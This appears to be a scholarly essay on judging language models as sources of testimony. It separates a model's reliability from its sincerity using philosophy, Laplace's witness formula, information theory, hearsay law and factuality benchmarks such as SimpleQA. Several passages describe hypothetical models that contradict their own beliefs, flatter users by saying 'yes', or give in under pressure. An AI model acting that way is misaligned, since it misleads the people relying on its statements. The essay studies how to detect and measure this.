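
Lackey contrasts such speakers with one who reports snow only when there is none. A hearer who knows about this habit can learn from the report by believing the opposite, as with a model that always answers wrongly. This requires knowledge of the speaker, whereas Henry can take Bertha at her word without knowing anything special about her. Both speakers are informative, but if we read their statements at face value, Bertha scores close to 100% and the snow reporter scores zero. The snow reporter's silence is less useful than his reports, because he may say nothing on some clear days as well as on snowy ones.

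Lackey concludes that whether someone is a source of knowledge depends on her reliability as a speaker, not as a believer. Her conclusion also covers people who know the facts but are poor sources. In a case that Graham adapts from Robert Nozick, a man visiting his mother in hospital tells her that her grandson, who has serious health problems, is fine. He knows this is true, but he would have said it even if the boy had been ill, to avoid upsetting her, so she doesn't come to know it. If we tested him only on days when the boy was well, he would be accurate and sincere every time. To discover the problem, we would also have to test him on days when the true answer was unwelcome.

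### Is such reliability an accident?

Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, thinks neither case refutes the traditional view that testimony passes on knowledge the speaker or someone before them already had. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved, but the biologists whose work she read do, and her lesson connects her pupils with them. She is the source of their belief but not of their knowledge. Graham has a variant that blocks this reply. A creationist teacher who has made herself an expert on fossils finds one on a field trip that proves ancient humans lived in the area. Nobody knew this before. She doesn't believe it, but she tells her pupils, and she wouldn't have told them unless it were true. If they now know it, they didn't get the knowledge from anyone who already had it.

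Faulkner says that Henry could learn from Bertha, but only by treating her as a thermometer. He would need grounds for thinking her statements reliable, and his knowledge would be inductive, like knowledge from any other sign. In a central case of testimony, by contrast, other people tell us what they believe. Graham replies that Henry has no theory about Bertha and responds to her exactly as he would to someone who knew about the deer. They disagree largely about which knowledge to call "testimonial", and Bertha's score is the same whoever is right. But the score matters more on Faulkner's view. If believing an insincere source is reasonable only when we have evidence of its reliability, then a user is entitled to believe the model only because of its measured track record.

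This kind of reliability may also be fragile. Bertha's depends on two lesions whose effects happen to cancel out, and if either healed, her statements would become false. Stella's depends on her sense of duty. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, another review, finds the case of the teacher compelling but points out that such people are rare. Far more often, people care about the truth when they form their beliefs and about other things when they decide what to say, as liars and flatterers do, so a sensible listener pays attention to what speakers really think. He also suspects that Stella's pupils were relying on assumptions about her beliefs. If they found out why she rejects evolution and thought that her faith had made her life better, some of them might come to reject evolution too.

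One can answer that Bertha's reliability is accidental only in its origin. Her statements now depend on what is in front of her, so if the animal had been a horse, she would have said "horse". Ibbieta's lucky answer to the guards did not depend on the facts like this. (Millikan might still say that Bertha's statements carry no information, because they don't match the facts for the normal reason.) Zimmerman's point about rarity is a good reason to care about sincerity in people, but it rests on how human speakers generally behave. Developers can train a model on what it says without knowing what it believes, so a gap between the two may be more or less common in models than in people, and we would have to find out which. The objection does show that a score is little help in predicting what will happen if the mechanism behind it changes.

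Graham thinks even a speaker's reliability is the wrong thing to focus on. He holds that a hearer's true belief is knowledge only if it has a safe basis, meaning that in all nearby possible situations where the hearer forms a belief in the same way, that belief is true. The test applies to the way of forming beliefs, not just to the particular belief. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 14 + 27 = 41, and the coin gives the right answer. The sum couldn't have been different, but the method could easily have led to a false belief about it. For the same reason, a model that guesses its way to a theorem shouldn't get credit just because theorems can't be false.

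A reliable speaker doesn't guarantee a safe basis for the listener's belief. Pierre arrives in Chicago for the first time and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, how to get to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and wouldn't give him directions unless they were right, but everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar. Pierre was lucky to pick her, so Lackey and Graham both deny that he knows where the tower is, even though Zoe herself would get an excellent score for reliability. Someone who uses an app without knowing which model answers may be in Pierre's position, even if the model that happened to answer is a good one.

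A hearer can also have a safe basis for a belief when the speaker has asserted something different. Alan sees colours inverted and has also inverted the colour words, without realising either. The sky looks yellow to him and he believes that it is yellow, but his word for yellow is "blue". When he tells his friend Eddie on the telephone, "The skies are blue", Graham counts him as asserting that they are yellow, yet Eddie comes to know that they are blue. Alan's sentence is true if we score it by the public meaning of "blue", and that seems the right way to score it if we want to know how accurate his friends' beliefs will be when they listen to him.

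All these arguments assume that we know which statements to count together. In Lackey's example, Fred's trustworthy friend Helen recommends a woman as an expert on birds, but the woman is unreliable. Lackey says that Fred isn't justified in believing what the woman tells him about albatrosses, however good his reasons for trusting Helen. Zimmerman asks why we should say that Fred used the unreliable method of trusting this woman about birds and not the reliable method of trusting people whom Helen recommends. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects any reliability score, since a model's answer about albatrosses is also an answer about animals and an answer in English, and the share of true answers may differ between these groups.

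### Being told something and being given evidence

Richard Moran, in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), rejects the comparison with a thermometer for a more basic reason. On his assurance view, a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and your reason to believe it is that she vouches for it, not simply that she has added to your evidence. A photograph, by contrast, can be evidence whether or not anyone meant you to see it, and it loses much of its value if you learn that someone staged it for you. People always make statements for an audience, and we don't normally discount the statements for that reason.

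Lackey objects that vouching for a statement doesn't make it more likely to be true. Suppose someone eavesdrops while a speaker tells a colleague some office news. The speaker has given the eavesdropper no assurance, but the eavesdropper seems to have as good a reason to believe the news as the colleague does. If the speaker is unreliable, neither of them should believe it. A defender of Moran can reply that only the colleague can demand an explanation from the speaker if the news turns out to be false.

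I find Lackey's objection convincing for prediction, which is what a reliability score is for. But the assurance view gives a reason to measure sincerity even when doing so wouldn't improve the predictions. Bertha vouches to Henry for something she believes is false, and he could reasonably resent this if he found out, even though his belief about the deer was true. A track record can't replace her assurance, because checking someone's record before believing her means treating her words as evidence rather than as an assurance. It isn't clear that anyone gives an assurance when a language model makes a statement.

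### Instruments, testifiers and a third kind of source

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, attributes the exclusion of machines from testimony to three assumptions about testifiers: that they intend to deliver testimony, that we can judge them as rational and responsible, and that we can place trust in them that they could betray. Sanford Goldberg says that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. Even Lackey, who doesn't require speakers to believe what they say, holds that testimony comes only from persons.

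Theories of instruments don't fit well either, because they deal with readings and signs, whereas a model produces sentences. Freiman first proposed a third category, technology-based belief, and then developed the concept of AI-testimony. A system gives AI-testimony if its output states a proposition or allows one to be inferred, if an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it with no other person directly involved, and if receiving it feels similar to hearing the same thing from a person. A message from my brother that my phone reads aloud is my brother's testimony. A recorded station announcement doesn't count as AI-testimony, because no AI composed it. Responsibility for AI-testimony stays with the people and institutions behind the system.

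This condition on who composed the content is useful for scoring, because a model that reads out a document may be as reliable as the document, and we shouldn't credit the model with the document's accuracy. But Freiman's definition is less helpful on how good the source must be. He holds that a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. He doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a lucky guess would seem to qualify. We still need to measure how often the output is right, whatever category we choose.

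Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by what the hearer does with the output, whatever its source. A hearer who takes a model's output at face value is regarding the model as a testifier, while one who works out something else from it is regarding it as an instrument. Suppose I keep my clock ten minutes fast. When it shows 1:55, I conclude that it is about 1:45. The clock is never right, but I can learn the time from it because its error is constant. On this view, an instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world. Chatbots have made regular errors too. When ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, with a word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. A philosopher who had noticed the pattern could put in the right word.

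So we can give a model's output two scores, one for the output at face value and one for what an informed user could recover by decoding it. Iizuka argues that decoding suits chatbots better than people, because it would be rude to keep rephrasing a question to discover a person's quirks, and because millions of people can share what they learn about the same chatbot.

Users who take output at face value may still ignore some of it, and Iizuka models this too. Let *a* be the probability that a statement is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of his resulting beliefs that are true is

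*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of the statements are true and the user judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of what he comes to believe is true. If his judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure remains 60%. These figures assume that users spot true and false statements equally well, which they may not. How good people are at this is an open question. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots undermine one of the usual methods, treating an expert style as a sign of expertise. People who can write like physicists have generally learned some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style whether or not the content is right.

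Petruzella starts from how people already treat chatbots. They tell a chatbot that it is wrong, accept its retraction as a correction and get frustrated when it is evasive, none of which they do with a thermometer. He concludes that people treat models as informants in ordinary conversation, and that they are inconsistent when they dismiss a model's claims about its own inner states without considering them. He doesn't claim that everyone behaves this way, and his evidence is mostly introspection and the design of the products.

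Even if Petruzella is right about the practice, models may not be informants in Craig's sense, because people could be treating them as something they are not. But if he is right, users will expect sincerity and often take output at face value, so a score that assumes careful decoding would overstate how well most of them do. Statements about inner states also raise a measurement problem unrelated to prejudice. We can check a model's statement that it is uncertain against how often it is wrong, but we have no agreed fact to compare with its statement that it finds a problem interesting. Petruzella himself points out that any training that shapes what a model says about its inner states gives us a reason to doubt those statements.

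### Indifference to the truth

Another argument is that the question of sincerity doesn't arise for models. Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" (1986) distinguished the liar from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to language models in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They separate soft bullshit, which involves only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

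Magnus similarly argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world, so even an instruction to answer truthfully is just more text. In his view, it can't be sincere or insincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. He considers an apparent counterexample, a language model that was trained on records of Othello games and developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that its training data contained only games, whereas a chatbot also learns from discussion of Othello and criticism of Shakespeare's play, any of which may affect its choice of move.

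Indifference to the truth explains how a chatbot could go wrong, but not how often it will. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth too, yet its readings are reliable because the temperature causes them. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that AI systems can give justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as they reliably track it. A model's connection to the truth would have to come from training, through text whose writers were mostly trying to get things right and through rewards for correct answers, or from tools that let the model look things up.

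Indifference to the facts still matters, because it removes one reason to expect a speaker's statements to track them. A liar has to pay attention to the facts in order to avoid them, so someone who understood Bertha's habit could have learned from her even before the operation. If someone talks without regard to the facts, their statements may carry no information about them. If models are like that, we can't infer their reliability from good intentions and have to measure it. The bullshit argument therefore makes reliability scores more important. It is more of a threat to sincerity scores, because if it is right, there are no beliefs to compare with the statements. However, Smolin and Wilder's results for highly capable models are some evidence against the argument.

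Separately, Magnus argues that a single reliability percentage for "chatbots" would make no sense, because the rate depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and because companies keep changing their products. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or the company may have fixed only that answer. He also distrusts the common method of asking a source about something we know and, if it answers well, relying on it for things we don't. ChatGPT 3.5 could describe the argument from inductive risk quite well, then go badly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

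These examples date from 2023 and don't show how often current models make such mistakes. The variation that worries him is also a problem for decoding, since users can't rely on a habit that disappears with the next update. But a particular version of a model can still be scored in a particular kind of setting, even if the variation is a reason not to give one general figure.

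## What can be worked out from statements and facts alone

Suppose one version of a model answers a thousand yes-or-no questions in one kind of setting, and 860 of its answers are true. Some of the 140 false answers may be sincere mistakes, and others may contradict what the model believes. Its developers want to know how many there are of each, because teaching the model more facts would reduce only the sincere mistakes.

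Let *a* now be the chance that the model's belief about a question is true, and *s* the chance that its statement matches its belief. Assume that the two are independent, so that the model is as likely to contradict a true belief as a false one. A yes-or-no answer can then be true in two ways. Either the belief is true and the statement matches it, which has probability *as*, or the belief is false and the statement contradicts it, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*). The chance *q* that the statement is true is therefore

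*q* = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

This formula is about two hundred years old. In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (third edition, 1820), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a witness who reports what someone has drawn from an urn. The witness may be mistaken or not, and may be trying to deceive or not, which gives four hypotheses. If only two reports are possible, his report is true when he is neither mistaken nor trying to deceive, and also when he is both.

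Now compare two models. Model A has true beliefs on 90% of questions and says what it believes 95% of the time. Model B has true beliefs on 95% of questions and says what it believes 90% of the time. For A, the formula gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. It gives 0.86 for B too, since swapping *a* and *s* changes nothing. On average, a thousand questions would produce these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
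|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | 855 | 855 |
| Sincere and wrong | 95 | 45 |
| Insincere and false | 45 | 95 |
| Insincere yet true | 5 | 5 |
| All true statements | 860 | 860 |

About two thirds of A's false statements are sincere mistakes, while about two thirds of B's contradict its beliefs. Someone who has only the statements and the facts sees the bottom row and can't tell which model produced it. When *a* and *s* are both 0, the formula gives 1, as with Lackey's Bertha, whose statements are true because her beliefs are false and she always lies about them.

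### Why a longer test does not help

Under these assumptions, asking more questions would give a more precise estimate of *q*, which is 0.86 for both models, but it wouldn't separate them. On every question, whether the right answer is yes or no, each model has a 0.86 chance of giving it. Any particular record of right and wrong answers is therefore equally probable from A and from B, so no calculation based on the record can show which model produced it.

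The record does narrow the possibilities, however. If we double each probability and subtract 1, so that a coin toss gives 0 and certainty gives 1, the formula becomes

2*q* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*s* − 1).

When *q* is 0.86, the left side is 0.72. Neither factor on the right can be larger than 1, so neither can be smaller than 0.72 if both are positive. It follows that if the model's beliefs are better than guesses, *a* and *s* both lie between 0.86 and 1. At one end of this range every false statement is a sincere mistake, and at the other every one is insincere. (There is also a solution in which both are 0.14 or less, but a model that was nearly always wrong and nearly always contradicted itself would be very strange.)

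A high enough reliability score is therefore also evidence of sincerity. If a model's beliefs are better than chance and its statements are true 99% of the time, it must say what it believes at least 99% of the time. This supports the remark by Evans and colleagues that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, but only for models that satisfy the assumptions.

Asking every question twice measures how much a model's answers vary, which reveals only some kinds of insincerity. If the model's belief stays the same and it decides independently each time whether to state it, its two answers agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². This is about 0.91 for A and 0.82 for B, so the repeats would distinguish them even without the facts. But a model with a steady reason to misreport some fact would give the same false answer both times.

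A second source doesn't separate the causes of error either, although it may help to establish the facts. Laplace considers two witnesses who are never mistaken but sometimes lie. If each tells the truth 90% of the time and the event is as likely as not, their agreement raises its probability to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. The calculation uses only how often each witness speaks truly, so it would come out the same if their false reports were mistakes. Laplace adds that agreement is much weaker evidence if witnesses who want to deceive can hear each other. Similarly, language models that learned from much of the same text may agree because they picked up the same mistake.

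### Learning from a constant liar

So far we have taken the statements at face value, but a user can also reverse them. Suppose a model has true beliefs on 90% of questions and contradicts them every time, so that *s* is 0. Only 10% of its statements are true, but a user who reverses them will be right 90% of the time. The user has to know that *q* is 0.10 but doesn't have to know why. A sincere model with true beliefs on 10% of questions would also have a *q* of 0.10, and reversing its statements would work equally well.

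Mutual information measures how much a source's answers reveal about the facts to someone who decodes them in the best way. We calculate it by comparing the user's uncertainty before and after hearing the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. If an answer is true with probability *q*, the uncertainty that remains after hearing it is

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

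The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5, because the user still has no idea which answer is right. It is 0 when *q* is 0 or 1, because the user can work out the right answer from a source that is always wrong as well as from one that is always right. When *q* is 0.9 or 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the uncertainty the answer removes, which in both of these cases is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per question.

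| Belief accuracy (*a*) | Sincerity (*s*) | True at face value | Right after decoding | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 86% | 86% | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |

The worst case for the user is a model that contradicts its beliefs half the time without any pattern. Even if it knew every answer, its statements would be no more informative than coin tosses. A model that always lies is much more informative, although it scores far worse when its statements are taken at face value.

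In the table's last row, the model's beliefs are nearly always false, but its insincerity makes its statements nearly always true. The statements still carry no more information about the facts than the beliefs do. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, explains why. Suppose that the facts affect the model's statement only by affecting its belief. Then anyone who could see the belief could produce equally informative statements by copying how the model turns beliefs into statements, including any random choices. So they could learn at least as much about the facts from the belief as from the statement.

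A model's statements therefore can't carry more information than its beliefs. With yes-or-no answers, they carry the same amount if the model always states its belief or always states the opposite, since the user can undo a constant reversal. Otherwise they carry less. For example, model A's beliefs carry 0.53 bits and its statements carry 0.42.

### Where the simple model fails

Sincerity often depends on the topic. Suppose that half the questions in a test are about the weather and half are about politics, and that a model has true beliefs on 90% of both. It always says what it believes about the weather and the opposite of what it believes about politics. Overall, half its statements are true, so someone who ignored the topics would conclude that they carry no information. When the topics are scored separately, each statement carries 0.53 bits of information, and the user only has to reverse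 the ones about politics. We can discover this without measuring sincerity, but we have to divide the questions in the right way, and a lie could depend on many things besides the topic.

Sincerity may also depend on what the model believes. Suppose a model's users like to hear "yes". Its beliefs are true 90% of the time. It always says "yes" when it believes the answer is yes, and half the time when it believes the answer is no. If the right answers are evenly balanced, its average sincerity is 75%, and the formula correctly gives a reliability of 70%. But 90% of its "no" answers are true, compared with only 63% of its "yes" answers. A user who knew this could learn about 0.17 bits per question, while one who knew only the overall 70% would estimate 0.12. If the model's insincerity depends on whether its belief is true, the formula will generally get even the overall reliability wrong, because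 we can no longer multiply *a* by *s*.

The share of true statements can also mislead when the right answers are not evenly balanced. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagines an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If the witness reports that the white ball was drawn, the probability that he is right is only 9/1008. In ten thousand draws, the white ball would come out about ten times, and he would correctly report it about nine times. But he would also falsely report it on about 999 of the 9,990 draws when the ball was black.

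This result depends both on the white ball being rare and on the witness having to say "white" whenever he lies about a black ball. If the urn held a thousand numbered tickets and the same witness said that number 79 had come out, his report would still be 90% likely to be true, although that number was just as improbable as the white ball. In ten thousand draws, he would name 79 correctly about nine times and falsely only about once, because his false reports would be spread over all the numbers.

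The numbered tickets also show what happens when a question has many possible answers. A false belief and an insincere statement no longer guarantee a true answer, because the model may move from one wrong answer to another. If there are *n* equally likely answers and errors and lies fall evenly on the alternatives, Laplace's result becomes

*q* = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

Having four options makes little difference for models A and B, since they rarely hold a false belief and contradict it on the same question. Both are still right about 86% of the time, and we still can't tell them apart. But the accuracy of a source that is always mistaken and always insincere falls from 100% to 33%. Bertha avoids this drop only because she confuses deer and horses in a fixed pattern, both in what she believes and in what she says.

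Lying also destroys more information when there are more options. A question with four equally likely answers has two bits of uncertainty. A sincere model whose beliefs are true 90% of the time removes about 1.37 bits. If it always lied, choosing at random among the three answers it didn't believe, it would remove only about 0.26 bits, because each lie would do little more than rule out one option. On questions like these, a constant liar is as informative as a sincere source only if its lies follow a pattern the user can reverse.

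Real errors and lies are seldom spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. Laplace points out that a witness is more likely to mistake a ticket for one that resembles it, and that a liar may have a motive for naming one ticket rather than another. He thought it would be very difficult to include all this in a formula. A model that gets a date wrong may likewise choose a nearby year, and one that gives in to a user will choose the answer the user suggested. Such patterns offer some hints about the cause of an error but don't prove it, because the user's suggestion may also be a common mistake that the model sincerely shares.

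The least safe assumption may be that every statement depends on the facts only through a belief. Suppose that a model's beliefs about some machine are no better than guesses, but it repeats what a manual says, and the manual is right 98% of the time. The model's statements are then true 98% of the time, while the formula would give 50%. Neither limit from the simple model applies here, because the statements carry much more information than the beliefs, and they are 98% reliable even though they match the beliefs only about half the time. Lackey's creationist teacher is a human example, because she bases her lesson on the evidence rather than her beliefs.

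### The lawyers' triangle

Courts have long had to decide when a statement can be evidence of a fact without anyone examining the speaker's mind. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom as evidence of what they assert, because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker when they are made. Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, drew the reasoning behind the rule as a triangle, with the statement at the lower left, the speaker's belief at the top and the fact at the lower right. Inferring the belief from the statement requires ruling out ambiguity and insincerity, and inferring the fact from the belief requires ruling out faulty perception and memory. If one can infer the fact directly from the statement, along the base of the triangle, the hearsay problem doesn't arise.

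It isn't always obvious that an inference depends on what someone believes. In 1971, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test on Amchitka, an island in Alaska. As Tribe explains, the trip is evidence that the test was reasonably safe only because it suggests that the chairman believed it was. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, so he may not have believed it, and if he did, he may have been wrong.

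A reliability score goes along the base of the triangle, directly from statement to fact. In a footnote, Tribe considers the view that this is always possible, because every inference from a statement to a fact depends only on how often the two occur together. He doubts that this view is coherent, but replies that even if we accept it, how often a person's statements match the facts may depend on her eyesight, her use of language and her tendency to lie. Learning about these can therefore change our estimate of how often they match.

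This reply doesn't show that a reliability score needs a sincerity score, because if we have checked enough of a model's statements in the setting we care about, the result already includes the effects of everything on Tribe's list. But his point matters when something changes. If developers made models A and B fully sincere without altering their beliefs, A's reliability would rise from 86% to 90% and B's would rise to 95%. If they corrected all the models' beliefs instead, A would reach 95% and B only 90%. We couldn't predict this difference from the original record.

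The triangle traces one path from a statement back to the fact it reports. Richard Friedman's "Route Analysis of Credibility and Hearsay" (1987) also considers the other ways the same statement could have come about, including those in which it is false. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a question whose two answers are equally likely. If the right answer is yes, A could have believed "yes" and said so (probability 0.855), or believed "no" and said the opposite (0.005), for a total of 0.86. If the right answer is no, A could have made a sincere mistake (0.095) or contradicted a true belief (0.045), for a total of 0.14. We decide how far to trust the "yes" by comparing these two totals, so we don't need to know how the 0.14 divides between mistakes and lies.

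David Schum, who studied evidence across law, psychology and intelligence analysis, added another step between the fact and the statement. His *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989) describes the assessment of credibility as a chain of inferences, and his *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence* (2005) names three attributes of a credible witness. Veracity is whether she believes what she reports. Objectivity is whether she bases that belief on what she observed rather than on what she expected or wanted. Observational sensitivity is how good her senses and the observing conditions were. To test the list, Schum collected 24 questions that lawyers ask about a witness's credibility from more than fifty treatises on evidence law, and each fitted under at least one attribute.

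Schum's division splits belief accuracy in two, since a false belief may come from poor evidence or from ignoring good evidence. The distinction is useful for a model that can search the web, which may find the right page and still rely on a wrong figure from its training. Schum also warns against believing a source merely because it had good access to the facts. However, adding a third step makes it even harder to tell from the record where an error arose. If each step in a yes-or-no chain independently preserves the right answer 95% of the time, the final statement is true about 86% of the time, so that score could come from small faults at all three steps or a larger fault at one.

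Schum dislikes the word "reliability" for human witnesses because he takes it to mean that a process gives consistent results, and whether we can believe a person is more complicated. For much the same reason, he says we need ancillary evidence about each attribute, meaning evidence about the witness beyond her testimony. A lawyer might ask whether she was wearing her glasses, stood to gain from the verdict, or told someone else a different story. Even a different story is hard to interpret, since she may have changed her mind in between. If a model gives one answer to a plain question and another under pressure, the difference is also hard to interpret unless we have some reason to think its belief stayed the same.

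Sometimes we can rule out a cause of error by choosing the situation carefully. Schum notes that in experiments on how well people detect faint sounds, researchers rarely have to consider veracity, because the subjects have no motive to lie about what they heard. The researchers can then attribute the errors to the subjects' hearing or to their expectations and wishes. This inference depends on knowing the subjects' motives, which the researchers could not learn by comparing the answers with the sounds.

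## Collecting statements and checking them

To score a model's reliability, researchers need a set of its statements and a judgement of whether each one is true. They choose questions, put them to the model, pick out the claims in its answers, establish the right answers and grade the claims. Then they have to find out how often the grading is wrong. A choice at any step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

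### Choosing and asking the questions

An influential early test was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. A model that has learned to imitate human writing may repeat them. The questions caught this kind of error well, but they weren't a sample of what people ask. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as saturated, meaning that leading models now do so well on it that their scores are not very informative.

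OpenAI's SimpleQA is a harder test, with 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o then got 38% of the finished set right. That score doesn't mean that most of what GPT-4o told people was false, because the writers had thrown out many of the questions that such models could answer.

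Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified by cutting SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions with doubtful answers. In the last stage, they dropped 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4% to 55.6%, about the drop we would expect if it had answered all 73 correctly.

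Selection can also affect some models more than others. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide which questions were hard. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. This is roughly the pattern we would see if selection most lowered the scores of the models used for it and closely related models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by only 1.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

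Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, partly avoid this problem. They describe four tests from Google DeepMind, in which models answer questions from memory, answer questions with a search engine, write about a supplied document and answer questions about images. For the memory test, FACTS Parametric, they began with topics that many users had shown interest in and kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had all got wrong. None of those five were among the models they then scored. The questions are still much harder than the ones people usually ask.

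A model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training, which researchers call contamination. This raises its score on those questions without making it more reliable on others. A model may fairly learn the same facts from Wikipedia, which contains every fact that FACTS Parametric tests. Anyone can download SimpleQA, and SimpleQA Verified reuses its questions. Cheng and colleagues keep about half of their questions private and have Kaggle, a data-science platform, run the tests. A model that did much better on the public half than on the private half would probably have trained on the public questions. Their reported scores average the two halves, so readers can't make this comparison.

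In all these tests, the model gets a plain question and has no obvious reason to lie, unlike in the MASK benchmark. The tester's main choice is whether to let the model look things up. With search and other tools, models get nearly everything on SimpleQA Verified right. Without them, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% right, GPT-5 51% and Claude Opus 4 19%. Claude Opus 4 left almost two thirds of the questions unanswered and was right on 54% of the rest. Some newer tests, such as AA-Omniscience, deduct points for wrong answers. Scores without tools are a poor guide to the answers of an assistant that always searches the web.

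It isn't clear whether models that reason at length before answering are more reliable on such questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found higher rates of false output in reasoning models on tests including TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. But on SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 52% right, compared with 40% for its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. Both models attempted nearly every question.

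### Establishing the right answer

For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and its answer, and another answered it without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They then gave a random 1,000 questions to a third person, and the automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong. After examining these, they attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the third person. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or original answers, so Wei and colleagues estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. Some of the faulty questions had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

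If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, the errors matter little for a model that scores 40%, but a model that scores 97% may have reached the limit of the test. Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, because a model that repeats the key's mistakes may have been trained on the key. It may instead have learned them from the source that the question writers used.

For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, proposed the answers, and three people checked each one against the web. Because they saw the proposed answer before judging it, they may have accepted some answers they wouldn't have reached on their own. SimpleQA avoids this problem by having a second person answer each question without seeing the first person's answer.

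Numerical answers need a margin of error. SimpleQA's answer key gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in various United Nations bodies in 2019, and the original grader marked 8,333 wrong. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges to the numerical questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same set of questions by 1.9 points.

Labels can also go out of date. In May 2025, a list that still named Francis as the Pope would have marked a correct answer wrong. Most test designers avoid the problem by choosing facts that don't change. For FACTS Search, the test with a search engine, three people had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the labels right for longer, but it leaves out changing facts, which models often get wrong.

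### Splitting a paragraph into claims

A short question lets the grader look for one claim. In SimpleQA Verified, the grader ignores anything the model adds, unless the addition contradicts the reference answer. One model correctly named Sri Prakasa as the governor of Assam in early 1949 and also gave the dates of his term. Only the name counts towards the score, though a reader may believe the dates too.

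FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made it possible to score every claim in a longer text. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. SAFE, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead. It also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself and leaves out claims irrelevant to the question.

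Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

> The official poverty rate in the United States was 11.4% in 2020, up from 10.5% the year before, when about 40 million people were poor. The increase probably came after five years of decline. The rate rose even though the government sent most households stimulus payments in 2020.

We first replace "it" with "the official poverty rate" and "the year before" with "2019". We can also drop "probably", because SimpleQA's rule is that a hedged answer counts as right or wrong if it settles on one possibility. This gives six claims to check.

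| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The official US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020 | True |
| The official US poverty rate was 10.5% in 2019 | True |
| About 40 million people in the US were poor in 2019 | False (about 34 million) |
| The increase from 2019 to 2020 came after five years of decline | True |
| The US government sent most households stimulus payments in 2020 | True |
| The official US poverty rate rose from 2019 to 2020 | True |

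Five of the six claims are true, or 83%, but there is no single correct way to count them. The last claim follows from the first two, and if we don't count it, the score is 80%. If we also leave out the hedged claim, the score is 75%. If we require every claim to be true, the paragraph fails.

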